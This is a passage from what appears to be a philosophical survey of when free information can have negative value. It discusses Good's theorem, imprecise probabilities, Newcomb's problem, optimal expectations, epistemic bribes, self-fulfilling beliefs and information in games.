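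The difficulty with this reply arises when she learns that the last column is ruled out. She then values the risky lottery at 1.22 and the safe one at 1.11, and she is free to take the risky one. To remain resolute, she has to choose against her preferences at that point. An expected utility maximizer never faces this conflict in Good's setting, because the plan that was best in advance is still best after each result.

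### Imprecise probabilities

Every agent so far has had a precise credence in each proposition. Some philosophers think that sparse or conflicting evidence may justify only a set of probability functions, and therefore a range of credences. Bradley and Steele (2016) ask in *Can free evidence be bad?* whether an agent with such credences should still welcome free information.

In their example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin will select an urn, and someone will draw a marble from it. She can bet on black, to win 3 or lose 1. Half the marbles are black and each is equally likely to be drawn, so every function in her set gives black a probability of 0.5 and the bet is worth 1. Suppose she can first find out which urn the coin selected. Either urn might hold anywhere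 from zero to ten black marbles, so whichever one she learns was selected, her credence in black will spread from 0.5 to the whole range between 0 and 1, an effect known as dilation. The bet's expected utility will then range from −1 to 3.

Her choice should depend on her decision rule. Under the gamma-maximin rule, she compares acts by their lowest expected utility in the set. Once she learns which urn it is, that value is −1 for betting and 0 for refusing, so she would refuse. If she doesn't learn, she will bet, for an expected utility of 1. She would therefore give up any amount of utility below 1 to remain ignorant.

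Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which forbids an act only if some alternative is better according to every function in the set. Under this rule, she may bet or refuse after learning which urn it is, and she can't tell beforehand which she will do. By the function that puts all the black marbles in urn X, learning is worth 1.5 if she will bet on X and refuse on Y, but −0.5 if she will do the opposite. One value is above the 1 she gets by not learning and the other is below it, so the rule allows her either to learn or to pay a small amount not to.

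They prove that this rule never forbids learning. For any function in the set, the agent may choose whichever act is best by that function after each result. By Good's theorem, doing so is at least as good, by that function, as choosing now. So not learning can't be better than everything learning might lead to. They accept this weaker guarantee, under which refusing free evidence is never the only permissible option, and argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does better. The rule still permits someone to pay to avoid learning about the urn, which seems a waste of money.

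An agent is better protected if she plans ahead. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, from July 2026, proves that even gamma-maximin gives information a value of at least zero if the agent evaluates whole plans in advance and can choose plans that ignore what she learns. In the urn example, the plan "bet, whichever urn it is" is worth 1 under every probability function in her set, the same as betting at once.

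Without such plans, the value of free information can be negative. Suppose an agent will see a signal of 0 or 1, and an act yields 1 if the signal matches a hidden digit and −1 if it doesn't. One probability function in her set assigns probability 1 to a match, another assigns probability 1 to a mismatch, and both assign probability 1/2 to each signal. She can guarantee herself 0 by doing nothing. But if she has to perform the act on one signal and do nothing on the other, the highest expected value she can guarantee is −1/2.

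The same paper notes that people who commission research are always free not to act on inconclusive results. That freedom is not quite enough. The agent in the urn example is free to bet after she learns which urn it is, and she refuses only because refusing is then the gamma-maximin choice. The theorem's guarantee holds for her only if she will keep to her plan, so this remedy has the same drawback as resolute choice.

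### Infinitely many results

Free information can also look bad to an agent with a single precise probability function if that function is only finitely additive. When no two of finitely many propositions can both be true, any probability function makes the probability that one of them is true equal to the sum of their probabilities. Most mathematicians also require this for infinite sequences of propositions, a condition called countable additivity, but Savage's axioms do not. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld (2008), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, point out that an agent whose function lacks countable additivity may pay to avoid free information.

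In a standard construction, someone tosses a fair coin and then picks a positive whole number. After heads, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. After tails, the agent considers every number equally likely, so each has probability zero, although she is certain that one of them will come up. Countable additivity rules this out, since infinitely many zeros add up to zero.

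She can bet on heads, to win 1 or lose 2. Her credence in heads is one half, so the bet is worth −0.5 and she declines it. Suppose she can learn the number before deciding. The number 7 has probability 1/128 given heads and zero given tails, so learning that it is 7 would make her certain of heads. So would learning any other number. She therefore knows in advance that she will accept the bet if she learns the number, and by her present credences that plan is worth −0.5, so she should refuse to learn it. She would conditionalize correctly on each possible number, but the change as a whole fails Condition M because her present credence in heads, given that she will become certain of heads, is still one half.

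Requiring countable additivity removes the example, and many writers would require it. Those who want to allow a fair lottery over all the whole numbers can reply instead that the difficulty arises only with infinitely many possible results. Suppose a display shows the number if it is at most 10 and otherwise reads "more than 10". She would accept the bet if she saw a number and decline it if she saw "more than 10", because that reading would make her almost certain of tails. Looking at this display is worth almost 0.5 to her, so she does better with it than with a more precise one that always shows the exact number. Every real instrument has only finitely many readings, and in that case Good's proof needs only finite additivity.

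### A peek in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. She can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A psychologist has already tested her and predicted her choice, putting $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the prediction was that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictions are right 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make.

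Evidential decision theorists treat an act as evidence about the states, so they use Jeffrey's formula. By that formula, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.9 · $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 · $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. So the agent should take only the opaque box.

Skyrms adds an offer to let the agent look into the opaque box before she chooses. The predictions are just as accurate for people who receive this offer. Once she has seen what is in the box, her choice can't be further evidence about it, so she will take both boxes and get $1,000 more than if she took only the opaque one. But people who take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty, so she now expects $101,000 if she looks and $900,000 if she doesn't. She should therefore refuse to look, even though looking is free and doesn't change what is in the boxes.

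Causal decision theorists evaluate an act using probabilities that the act doesn't influence. If q is the agent's credence that the million is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 · q and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. She will take both boxes whether she looks or not, so looking is worth nothing and she has no reason to refuse. Skyrms explains why the theorem should hold for such agents more generally. In the version of causal decision theory that Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper developed, a state specifies what each act would bring about, as in the student's redefined table. This is Savage's theory in different terms, so Good's proof carries over.

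Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, doubts that this is the whole explanation. An evidential decision theorist can also use Savage's framework by choosing states independent of her acts, such as "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". He traces the failure to the proof's weights for the possible findings, which are correct only if each finding has the same probability whether or not the agent looks. Suppose the agent is almost certain that she will refuse to look and will take one box. She is then almost certain that the million is there, so the proof's formula gives looking a value of nearly $1,001,000. That is too high for an evidential decision theorist, because her credence that the million is there would fall if she decided to look.

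He also describes cases in which a causal decision theorist should refuse free information. In one, she must choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected her to look, the black box contains $1 and the white box nothing. If the predictor expected her not to look, the white box contains $2 and the black box nothing. She thinks the two predictions equally likely. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box, which has an expected value of $1. If she does look, she will become confident that the predictor expected this and will take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by her present credences.

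She loses because looking also tells her that she has looked, which is evidence about the boxes that she can get only by looking. The weather itself is irrelevant. A defender of the theorem can reply that what she actually learns, "I looked, and it is raining" or "I looked, and it is dry", isn't a member of a partition whose probabilities are independent of her choice.

A further case of Schwarz's is harder to deal with in this way. A psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks the agent would take if nothing favoured either. An agent who trusts the psychologist expects to get the dollar if she chooses without further information. A friend offers the agent a 90 per cent reliable note about which box holds the dollar. If she read it, she would follow it and expect only 90 cents, so she should leave it unread. The proof equates the value of choosing now with the expected utility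 of the best act. For an agent who has no idea which box she will take, that utility is 50 cents, although she expects a dollar from choosing. Causal decision theory therefore preserves the theorem in the original Newcomb problem, but not in every case where someone has predicted the agent's choices.

### Letting the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow's advice to let one's act depend on the answer to a question, whenever this is free, needs fewer assumptions than Good's theorem. They call this principle Conditionality. A question here is a partition of possible answers. For example, someone who can bet on heads or on tails could let her bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow. She would then have four options:

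- heads if it rains and heads if it doesn't
- heads if it rains and tails if it doesn't
- tails if it rains and heads if it doesn't
- tails if it rains and tails if it doesn't

Two of these four are her original bets, described at greater length, so the best of the four is at least as good as the better of the original two. This is nearly the whole proof. It requires only that she rank her options consistently, so that adding to them can't make the best one worse. She doesn't have to maximize expected utility or update in any particular way. Someone with circular preferences could perhaps reject the principle.

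The agent can act on the answer without learning it herself. For example, she could program a computer to place her bet according to what the coin is made of. The car buyer who told a friend to buy the car if it passed and to walk away if it failed used the same method. The answers must still form a partition, but only because the instructions would otherwise conflict or leave gaps. An instruction to buy a car if it is Japanese and not to buy it if it has four-wheel drive can't be carried out for a Toyota Land Cruiser, which is both.

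Good's theorem follows from Conditionality if every observation gives the complete answer to some question, and if choosing after learning the answer has the same result as choosing in advance what to do for each possible answer.

The unmarked clock is a counterexample to the claim about observations. What the observer might learn at one position of the hand is compatible with what she might learn at the next, so these findings aren't mutually exclusive answers to any question. If a machine read the hand exactly and bought her the odd ticket when the number was odd and the even ticket when it was even, she would gain 40 cents every time. When she relies on her own glance, her purchase also depends on where the hand is, but she always buys the wrong ticket. Conditionality doesn't recommend this, since she could do 60 cents better by buying no ticket wherever the hand is.

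The Allais gambles are a counterexample to the claim about choosing afterwards. Suppose the chooser can plan to choose between C and D according to whether the number is above 11. If it is, C and D both pay a million, so the four possible plans amount to just C and D. She picks D and is no worse off than before. Looking makes her worse off only because she may no longer want D once she knows that the number is 11 or less.

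The same approach works for the other examples if the agent can hand over her decision. In the urn example, she can leave an order to bet no matter which urn the coin selects. In the example with infinitely many numbers, she can leave an order to bet only if the number is at most 10. Ye's principle also covers choices between two sources of information. As in Blackwell's theorem, the more informative source allows every pattern of behaviour that the other does, so an agent who keeps to the best plan can't lose by choosing it.

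Conditionality recommends looking in fewer cases than Good's theorem does. It recommends looking only when this lets the agent make her act depend on the answer in the way she now thinks best. Looking may not let her do this if she can't rely on herself to follow a plan and has no computer or friend to act for her. The principle then leaves open whether she should look.

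## Choosing beliefs for comfort or for accuracy

Most of the people who refused free information in these cases worried about the choice they would make after getting it. Beliefs can also matter to someone apart from the choices they lead to. A person might want to choose a belief because it is comforting, or because having it would make her more accurate overall.

### The taxi driver and the mystery play

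In an old story, a taxi driver takes a passenger to the theatre to see a murder mystery. The tip disappoints him, so he threatens to tell her who the murderer is. She would pay him to keep quiet, even though the information is true and free and she has no decision to make about the murder.

Good's theorem doesn't imply that she should listen, because information is free only if it leaves the utilities of outcomes unchanged. Suppose an evening of suspense is worth 10 to her and an evening of watching the play with the answer in mind is worth 4. Not knowing is part of the better outcome, so hearing the answer lowers her utility by 6, as a fee of that size would. But she should still listen if the answer is useful enough. Suppose a friend had offered her a prize worth 10 for naming the murderer before the curtain rose, and there were five equally likely suspects. A guess would be worth 2 and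 the driver's answer 10, so the gain of 8 would outweigh the loss of 6 from the spoiled evening.

This defence of the theorem would be too easy if it worked for every refusal, since one can always say that a person who refuses information must dislike knowing it. But there is separate evidence that the passenger dislikes knowing the ending before she sees the play. She bought a ticket to a play that people attend for the suspense, and she will be happy to discuss the ending on the way home.

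### Looking forward and dreading

Anticipatory utility is economists' term for the pleasure or dread people feel now about what they expect later. It can give someone a reason to avoid information much more serious than the ending of a play. Suppose a woman has an even chance of having inherited Huntington's disease, which is incurable. A free test would tell her for certain, but the result would not change anything she plans to do. She values a healthy future at 10 and an ill one at 0.

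If her pleasure in looking forward equals her expected utility, it is now 5. After the test it will be 10 or 0 with equal probability, which still averages 5, so she has no reason to take or refuse the test. To explain a refusal, we have to assume that her feelings don't rise in proportion to her credence. For example, being half sure that she is healthy might feel nearly as good as being certain, and be worth 7. The test would then lower her average pleasure from 7 to 5.

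Information had value in Good's theorem because the curve of expected utility was convex, but this woman's feelings follow a concave curve. If the result could also help her decide whether to have children or when to retire, she would have to weigh that benefit against the effect on her feelings. Refusing the test can be rational and consistent with the theorem, because the test changes how she will feel and her feelings are part of the outcome. She also isn't choosing what to believe, since her evidence supports her credence of one half and she is only declining evidence that would change it.

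### Optimal expectations

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, go further and suppose that people's beliefs are themselves set at whatever level makes their lives go best on average. An optimist enjoys the future more in advance, but she also acts on her optimism, and this makes her results worse. She can't enjoy believing that she will be rich next year while saving as if she won't be. The two economists define well-being as the average, over all the periods of a person's life, of how well off she feels in each. With one period of looking forward and one in which the results arrive, this is

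W = ½ · (expected utility by the credences she has) + ½ · (expected utility by the true probabilities),

where both terms are for the act that looks best to her by the credences she has. Optimal expectations are the credences that make W as large as possible. The only limit on them is that she can't give a positive probability to something that is really impossible.

Suppose the used-car buyer is looking at a car whose true probability of being sound is 0.3. As before, a sound car is worth +10 to her and a faulty one −10.

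| Her credence in a sound car | Act | Utility she looks forward to | Utility she gets on average | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Buy | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| 1 | Buy | 10 | −4 | 3 |

An honest buyer refuses the car and scores 0. A buyer who is certain that the car is sound scores 3, which is half of 10 plus half of −4. A mildly optimistic buyer does worse than both, because she makes the same bad purchase but enjoys the prospect less. If a faulty car were worth −20, buying would bring −11 on average, certainty would score −0.5, and the honest credence would be best. Realism is therefore more favourable when the stakes are higher. Brunnermeier and Parker cite some evidence of this pattern. In many psychological experiments, people are most optimistic when their pay doesn't depend on the probabilities they report, while weather forecasters and professional odds-makers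 predict very accurately.

A little optimism does more good when the decision isn't all or nothing. Suppose an investor can stake any amount x on a venture, and the true probability of winning is 0.6. She will win or lose x, and tying up the money costs her x²/200 either way. If her credence in winning is q, she will judge the best stake to be 100(2q − 1).

| Her credence in winning | Stake | Utility she looks forward to | Utility she gets on average |
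|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.61 | 22 | 2.42 | 1.98 |
| 0.62 | 24 | 2.88 | 1.92 |

An error of 0.01 adds 0.42 to what she looks forward to and takes only 0.02 from what she gets. Doubling the error roughly doubles the gain, to 0.88, but quadruples the loss, to 0.08. Economists call the gain first-order and the loss second-order. The loss starts out tiny because the honest stake is the best one, and small changes near the best stake barely affect what she gets.

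In this simplified example, W keeps rising until the investor is certain of winning and stakes 100. In their own investment model, Brunnermeier and Parker assume that an investor with almost nothing left would value a little more money enormously. Under that assumption, optimal beliefs always assign some probability to a loss. Their investor either takes a bolder position than an honest investor would or bets in the opposite direction, and may buy something like a lottery ticket even though it loses money on average.

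They also show that people who start out identical can end up disagreeing. In one example, an asset has a 0.75 probability of doing well. At the market price, 78 per cent of investors put this probability at 0.82 and buy the asset, and 22 per cent put it at 0.38 and bet against it. Both beliefs give the same well-being, though neither is correct.

### Who sets the beliefs?

Someone can work out that certainty scores 3 only by knowing that the true probability is 0.3, and the buyer no longer knows this once she is certain. Brunnermeier and Parker answer that nobody sets the beliefs deliberately. They describe the process as "hard-wired and subconscious", and they assume that people are unaware of their bias and can't work backwards from it to the true probabilities. This might happen if people approach a task with high hopes and then question those hopes more carefully when more depends on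 them. On this reading the buyer, like Aesop's fox, has not broken the rule against choosing one's beliefs. The model may explain why people are optimistic, but it isn't a recommendation to be optimistic.

In an older model by George Akerlof and William Dickens, which Brunnermeier and Parker discuss, people do foresee their own self-deception. Workers with accurate beliefs choose an industry, knowing that they will later play down its dangers to feel less afraid and may then fail to invest in safety equipment. They can count this change of belief among the effects of taking the job and evaluate it using their present utilities and beliefs.

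The buyer could do the same if someone offered her a pill that would make her certain. She would judge the pill by her present credence of 0.3, and could count the pleasure of looking forward as part of the outcome. If that pleasure has weight w and the results have weight 1 − w, the pill scores 10w − 4(1 − w), so she should take it only if w is above 2/7. A few happy days before several years with a bad car would hardly have that much weight.

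Counting the 10 in this calculation also needs a justification. The 10 is the score that her new credence gives to buying, and scores from a function one has swapped in are normally no reason for the swap. Brunnermeier and Parker can count it because they assume that she actually feels that much better while she waits. If she hardly thought about the car until she collected it, the 10 would not correspond to anything in her life. Brunnermeier and Parker also hold that any change in what she does because of distorted beliefs can only lower her well-being, which agrees with the proof that swapped beliefs can't improve one's acts.

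Information causes more trouble for the model. Brunnermeier and Parker cite work by Andrew Caplin and John Leahy, and by Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler, showing that when people decide whether to acquire information, their feelings about the future create difficulties for expected utility theory and for inferring preferences from choices. The medical test shows how these difficulties affect optimal expectations. If the woman doesn't take the test, her optimal belief is that she is certainly healthy, and W is half of 10 plus half of 5, or 7.5. A conclusive test would rule out this belief whenever the result was bad, so W would fall to 5. The model seems to explain why she would refuse the test.

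But a woman who is certain that she is healthy expects the test to confirm it, so she has no reason to avoid it unless she suspects that her confidence is unfounded, and the model assumes that she doesn't. The model's result also depends on the test being perfect. If a bad test result left a 1 per cent chance that she was healthy, the model would allow her to remain certain of her health, and the test would do her no harm. People who stay away from clinics are probably more aware of their own hopes than the model assumes, and would find a 99 per cent chance of being ill hard to ignore.

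### A bribe from the summerhouse

Comfort is an odd reason to hold a belief because it has nothing to do with whether the belief is true. Accuracy seems a much better reason. Epistemic decision theory applies decision theory to credences, with accuracy as the utility. Its supporters hope to justify rules such as conditionalization by showing that people who follow them can expect to be closer to the truth.

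They often measure inaccuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each credence and the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. A lower score is better.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves published a difficult case for this approach in 2013, which Joyce and Weatherson quote and discuss in *Accuracy and the Imps* (2019). In Greaves's case, Emily is walking through a garden where a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse and may come out in a minute. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − x/2 of coming out.

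If Emily believes what she sees, x is 1 and each child in the summerhouse has an even chance of coming out, so her best credence that any given child will come out is 0.5. She is then exactly right about one proposition and off by a half on ten, for a score of 10 · 0.25/11, or about 0.23. If she can convince herself that there is no child in front of her, x is 0, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of it. She is then completely wrong about one proposition and exactly right about ten, for a score of 1/11, or about 0.09. No value of x between 0 and 1 does as well as 0, because the expected total of her squared errors is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which rises from 1 when x is 0 to 2.5 when x is 1.

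So a person who wanted only to be accurate would apparently deny what is in plain view. Philosophers call this an epistemic bribe, and most people would think Emily irrational if she accepted it. The case doesn't conflict with the earlier proof about swapped beliefs, because the children respond directly to Emily's belief and not to anything she does.

### Counting every proposition

Joyce and Weatherson reply that the bribe looks good only because the score leaves out most of what Emily believes. Anyone with credences about eleven children also has credences about combinations of them. For example, before the bribe, Emily gives a credence of 0.5 to the proposition that the child on the grass is there if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out. After the bribe, she gives it 0, although it is then certain to be true. Her credences in other combinations become more accurate, such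 as the proposition that the first two summerhouse children both come out, so one has to add up the gains and losses across all of them.

There are 2,048 complete descriptions of which of the eleven children are outside. After the bribe, Emily is certain of a false one, in which the ten are outside and the child on the grass doesn't exist. The true description differs only about that child. Emily is completely wrong about every proposition that is true in just one of these two descriptions, and right about the rest. She is therefore wrong about exactly half of all the propositions about the children, which gives her an average score of 0.5, the worst possible for anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability. If she had believed her eyes, her score would have been just under 0.25.

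Joyce and Weatherson use a weather example to defend counting these combinations against the objection that nobody cares about most of them. Ankita forecasts one storm for the week, with a 75 per cent chance that it comes on Wednesday and a 25 per cent chance on Thursday. Bojan forecasts no rain on any day. The storm comes on Thursday. Scored day by day, Bojan's squared errors add up to 1 and Ankita's to 1.125, so he seems to have done better. But the daily scores leave out that she was right about there being a storm in the middle of the week and he was wrong.

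The example makes a good case for counting some combinations, but it is less clear that all of them should count equally. Joyce and Weatherson admit that their result covers only bribes that make a person certain of a complete description that is false. They describe a gentler bribe that it doesn't cover. Ankita knows that one event has a chance of 0.9 and another a chance of 0.5, and her credences match. If she raises the first credence to 0.91, the second event will become certain, and she can be certain of it. Even if all sixteen propositions about the two events count, her expected score improves from about 0.15 to about 0.05.

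### Having a belief and bringing it about

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, accept that the bribe can make Emily more accurate but still think she would be irrational to take it. They start from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If he buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, that mistake is in her record. An act is good if it makes the world more like what the agent wants, and a belief is good if it matches the world as it is. A detective who slipped butter into the man's basket would make her record correct, but she would no longer be keeping a record of his shopping.

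Konek and Levinstein therefore evaluate the act of bringing oneself to have certain credences separately from the state of having them. They judge the act by its consequences, as they would judge building a particle collider in order to learn physics. For someone who wants only accuracy, taking the bribe is the best such act. They judge the state by how accurate the person should estimate it to be, given her evidence. After taking the bribe, Emily still has conclusive evidence that there is a child in front of her, so she should think that being certain of all eleven children would be more accurate than having her current credences. In their view, a person is epistemically irrational when she ought to prefer another state to her own in this way.

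The two evaluations give different answers in some of Greaves's other cases. In one, Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. In another, Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her the less she expects it.

| Case | Chance of the event, if credence in it is x | Most accurate credence to bring about | Credence one can rationally have |
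|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's jump | x | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Alice's promotion | 1 − x | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A critic can object that a rule is a poor means to accuracy if it sometimes leaves a person less accurate than she could have been. Konek and Levinstein compare two ways of making sure that your partner wants the birthday present you give her. You can find out what she would like, or you can buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill may well be more reliable, but the present was supposed to fit her wishes. Similarly, they say, good rules for belief are a means to accuracy that comes from fitting one's credences to the world.

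In *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, Marxen reports a different argument for disqualifying the bribe, from the philosopher James Joyce, Weatherson's co-author. Joyce allows that someone might choose a credal state for her future self, but points out that she will then have to use it to make estimates and price bets. So the state must be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks most accurate on the supposition that she has it. On the supposition that Emily is certain there is no child on the grass, being certain of all eleven children looks more accurate. The bribed state is therefore not ratifiable, and it gives her no reason to abandon her honest credences. Marxen gives the example of a football lying near Emily. She couldn't rely on her certainty that no child was in front of her when deciding whether to kick it as hard as she could.

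### Beliefs that make themselves true

Carr argues in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that self-fulfilling beliefs are harder to explain away than self-defeating ones. Suppose your perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you will do it. Suppose also that your prior credence in success, conditional on this being true, was 0.5. Conditionalization then requires a credence of 0.5. But if your credence is y, your expected squared error is y(1 − y), which is 0.25 when y is 0.5 and zero when y is 0 or 1. If you want to be accurate, you should become certain of success or certain of failure, and it doesn't matter which.

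Carr finds nothing wrong with a credence of 0.5 here. What the teacher said is no more evidence for success than for failure, and it would be strange if it supported complete confidence in either but nothing in between. Joyce had suggested in an earlier paper that one could approve of adopting a credence and still criticize the resulting state. That doesn't help in this case, because someone who is certain of success will succeed, so there is nothing wrong with the resulting state. The only fault is in how she became certain, yet that is the step she should take if her aim is accuracy.

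The usual proofs that conditionalizing maximizes expected accuracy avoid this conflict because they ignore the effect of a credence on the world. Their formulas score each possible set of credences in every possible world, including worlds where nobody has those credences. Carr wants to keep these formulas, since they support conditionalization, but denies that they express the aim of being accurate. If you know that certainty will make you exactly right, a formula that gives certainty a poor score isn't measuring how accurate you can expect to be. In Carr's view, until someone explains what it does measure, the proofs don't show why we should conditionalize.

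Konek and Levinstein would also allow a credence of 0.5 in the handstand, which works like Bob's jump. They disagree with Carr about what justifies the formulas. They think the formulas estimate how well a state of mind fits the world, no matter who is in that state. Carr thinks the formulas make sense only as measures of abstract mathematical functions, because in a world where nobody has the credences, there is no state of mind to assess.

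Cases involving mind-reading children or perfectly reliable yoga teachers are rare, and Richard Pettigrew has used the strangeness of Emily's case to defend taking the bribe. According to Marxen, he suggests that people judge beliefs by checking them against the evidence. This rule of thumb is quick and nearly always agrees with the aim of accuracy, so we shouldn't be surprised if it fails in a bizarre case.

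Marxen replies that self-fulfilling beliefs are common. For example, Sony has to take a mathematics course and will do badly unless he does some unpleasant preparation first. He will prepare unless he becomes too pessimistic, and judging by his history, there is an even chance that he will become too pessimistic. A credence of 0.5 that he will do badly fits his evidence and has an expected squared error of 0.25. If he became certain that he would do badly, he wouldn't prepare, he would almost certainly do badly, and his expected error would be close to zero. Similarly, someone unsure whether he will use his toothbrush again could become certain that he won't, throw it away as a result, and so turn out to be right. Ratifiability doesn't rule out these beliefs, because certainty looks most accurate on the supposition that Sony is certain.

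These examples seriously weaken Pettigrew's defence, since a rule of thumb that failed this often would be a poor one. They are less of a problem for Konek and Levinstein, whose view allows Sony to have a credence of 0.5. Marxen objects to their view on other grounds, using the example of a trader choosing between two cars. The trader should take into account how buying a car will change its market value, even though how a car came to have its price isn't what makes it valuable. Likewise, a person whose rationality consists in acquiring accuracy should take into account how adopting a credence will affect its accuracy. But Konek and Levinstein can agree about the trader, because buying a car is an act. They deny that having a rational belief is like making a purchase, which the comparison requires.

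Sony presumably cares more about passing the course than about predicting his result correctly. If he becomes certain that he will do badly, he probably will, so his pessimism would satisfy Condition M, or very nearly. It would still harm him, because it would change his result as well as his beliefs. Judged by his present functions, becoming certain is an act with a bad outcome, and he should avoid it if he can.

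### Is a credence an option?

Greaves's case treats a credence as something an agent can choose. Caie, in *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, tests this idea by taking it literally. He treats each possible credal state as an option and uses causal decision theory to evaluate it, asking how accurate the agent would be if she adopted it. He argues that in most cases she has no answer to this question.

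His simplest example is an agent whose only credences are about whether it is raining. She could have any credence from 0 to 1, so she has infinitely many options. To evaluate a credence of 0.7, she needs to know whether it would be raining if her credence were 0.7. Nearly always, that is the same as whether it is raining now. But in some strange possibilities, her having that credence would start or stop the rain, and she has no credences about those possibilities. The expected accuracy of the option is therefore undefined, as it is for infinitely many others. Caie argues that the theory then can't distinguish permitted credences from forbidden ones, so it must permit all of them, forbid all of them, or not assess them.

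Giving her more propositions to think about doesn't solve the problem, because each one adds more credences she could adopt and more questions about what would happen if she did. Caie grants that an agent could escape by ruling out infinitely many of the strange possibilities. Most people would say they do this, since they assume their opinions don't affect the weather. The argument is therefore strongest against the claim that every rational believer must compare all the credences she could adopt.

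The others are more doubtful that credences are options at all. Carr says that adopting a credence is presumably involuntary, and suggests that epistemic decision theory can evaluate believers from the outside without telling them what to do. Joyce and Weatherson aren't sure that accepting a bribe is conceptually possible, and they want credences that are accurate now, not credences that cause accuracy later. Konek and Levinstein accept that a person can act to bring about a credence, but they assess that act like any other and say that it has no bearing on whether the credence is rational.

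Ankita's gentle bribe shows where they still disagree. By Konek and Levinstein's standard, she would be irrational to accept it, because she would have a credence of 0.91 in something whose chance she knows to be 0.9. Joyce and Weatherson leave the case open and find it much less obvious that Ankita should refuse than that Emily should. Caie is not convinced that bribes refute the theory. He notes that in ethics, too, it can be hard to tell whether an unwelcome consequence of a simple theory is a counterexample or a discovery. Ankita can decide without settling any of this. Accepting would make the second event certain to happen, so unless she cares only about accuracy, her decision should depend mainly on whether she wants that event to happen.

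## Information and preferences in games

The children in the summerhouse responded to Emily's beliefs rather than her actions. Ordinary people cannot read minds, but they often know what a rival has learned or what she wants, and they act accordingly. Game theory studies decisions in which each player's outcome depends on what the others do. Its main tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only her own. Good's theorem and the proof about exchanging functions both assume that everyone else's behaviour stays fixed, so they can fail when other people respond to what an agent knows or wants.

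### A player who does better ignorant

Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* uses a game from Martin Osborne. A row player chooses Top or Bottom while a column player chooses Left, Middle or Right. One of Middle and Right is lucky for the column player and the other is unlucky, and each is equally likely to be the lucky one. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

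| | Left | Lucky column | Unlucky column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose neither player knows which column is lucky. If she picks Middle or Right, she expects 0.15 against Top and 1.5 against Bottom. Left gives her more in both cases, 0.2 and 2, so she plays Left. He can work this out, so he plays Bottom, and both get 2.

Now suppose she finds out which column is lucky, and he knows that she has. The lucky column pays her more than Left whatever he does, so she will choose it. Bottom would then give him nothing, so he plays Top, and she gets 0.3. She should therefore refuse the information, although it is true and free. (Osborne's version has a variable in the top row, here set so that her payoffs are small. At its highest permitted value, the informed player still gets only 1.5.)

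For the column player, the row player's act is part of the state. If his act were fixed, Good's theorem would hold, and the information would be worth 0.1 to her if he played Top and 1 if he played Bottom. But he plays Bottom if she declines the information and Top if she learns it, so her choice changes the probabilities of the states, just as starting the engine changed the amount of gasoline in the tank.

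Osborne explains that games differ from ordinary decisions because a person deciding alone can always ignore what she learns. The column player could promise to ignore the information and play Left, but the row player would have no reason to believe her, because breaking the promise would give her a higher payoff whatever he did.

If she could learn in secret, he would still play Bottom and she would get 3. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that we should put both possibilities, informed and uninformed, into one larger game instead of comparing the equilibria of two separate games. Suppose the row player thinks she is informed with probability q. Bottom is then worth 2(1 − q) to him and Top is worth 1, so he plays Bottom if q is below one half, and she gets 2 if uninformed and 3 if informed. If q is above one half, he plays Top, and she gets 0.2 if uninformed and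 0.3 if informed. She is better off informed in both cases. Neyman proves that, in a larger game of this kind, a player is never worse off in equilibrium when only that player's information improves. Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, similarly finds that free information again has non-negative value if we drop the assumption that everyone knows who knows what.

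So the column player is hurt by the row player's belief about what she knows, while the knowledge itself helps her. But if she can't learn without being noticed, she has to choose between a payoff of 2 without the information and 0.3 with it.

Sellers of used cars can face the same choice. Suppose half of used cars are sound and half are faulty. A sound car is worth 8 to its owner and 10 to a buyer, and a faulty one is worth 0 to its owner and 2 to a buyer. If nobody knows whether a car is sound, it is worth 4 on average to the owner and 6 to the buyer, so a sale at 5 benefits each of them by 1. Now suppose the owner has the car inspected, and the buyer knows this but can't see the report. The owner would keep a sound car at a price of 5, so the buyer expects a faulty one and will pay at most 2. The owner would sell a sound car only for 8 or more, which is above the buyer's average value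 of 6. Only faulty cars are sold, and if their price is 1, the owner's expected gain falls from 1 to 0.5. George Akerlof described this kind of market failure in 1970. Wheeler notes that dealers overcame it with certificates and warranties, which let customers learn what the dealer knows, but that keeping dealers as ignorant as their customers would also work.

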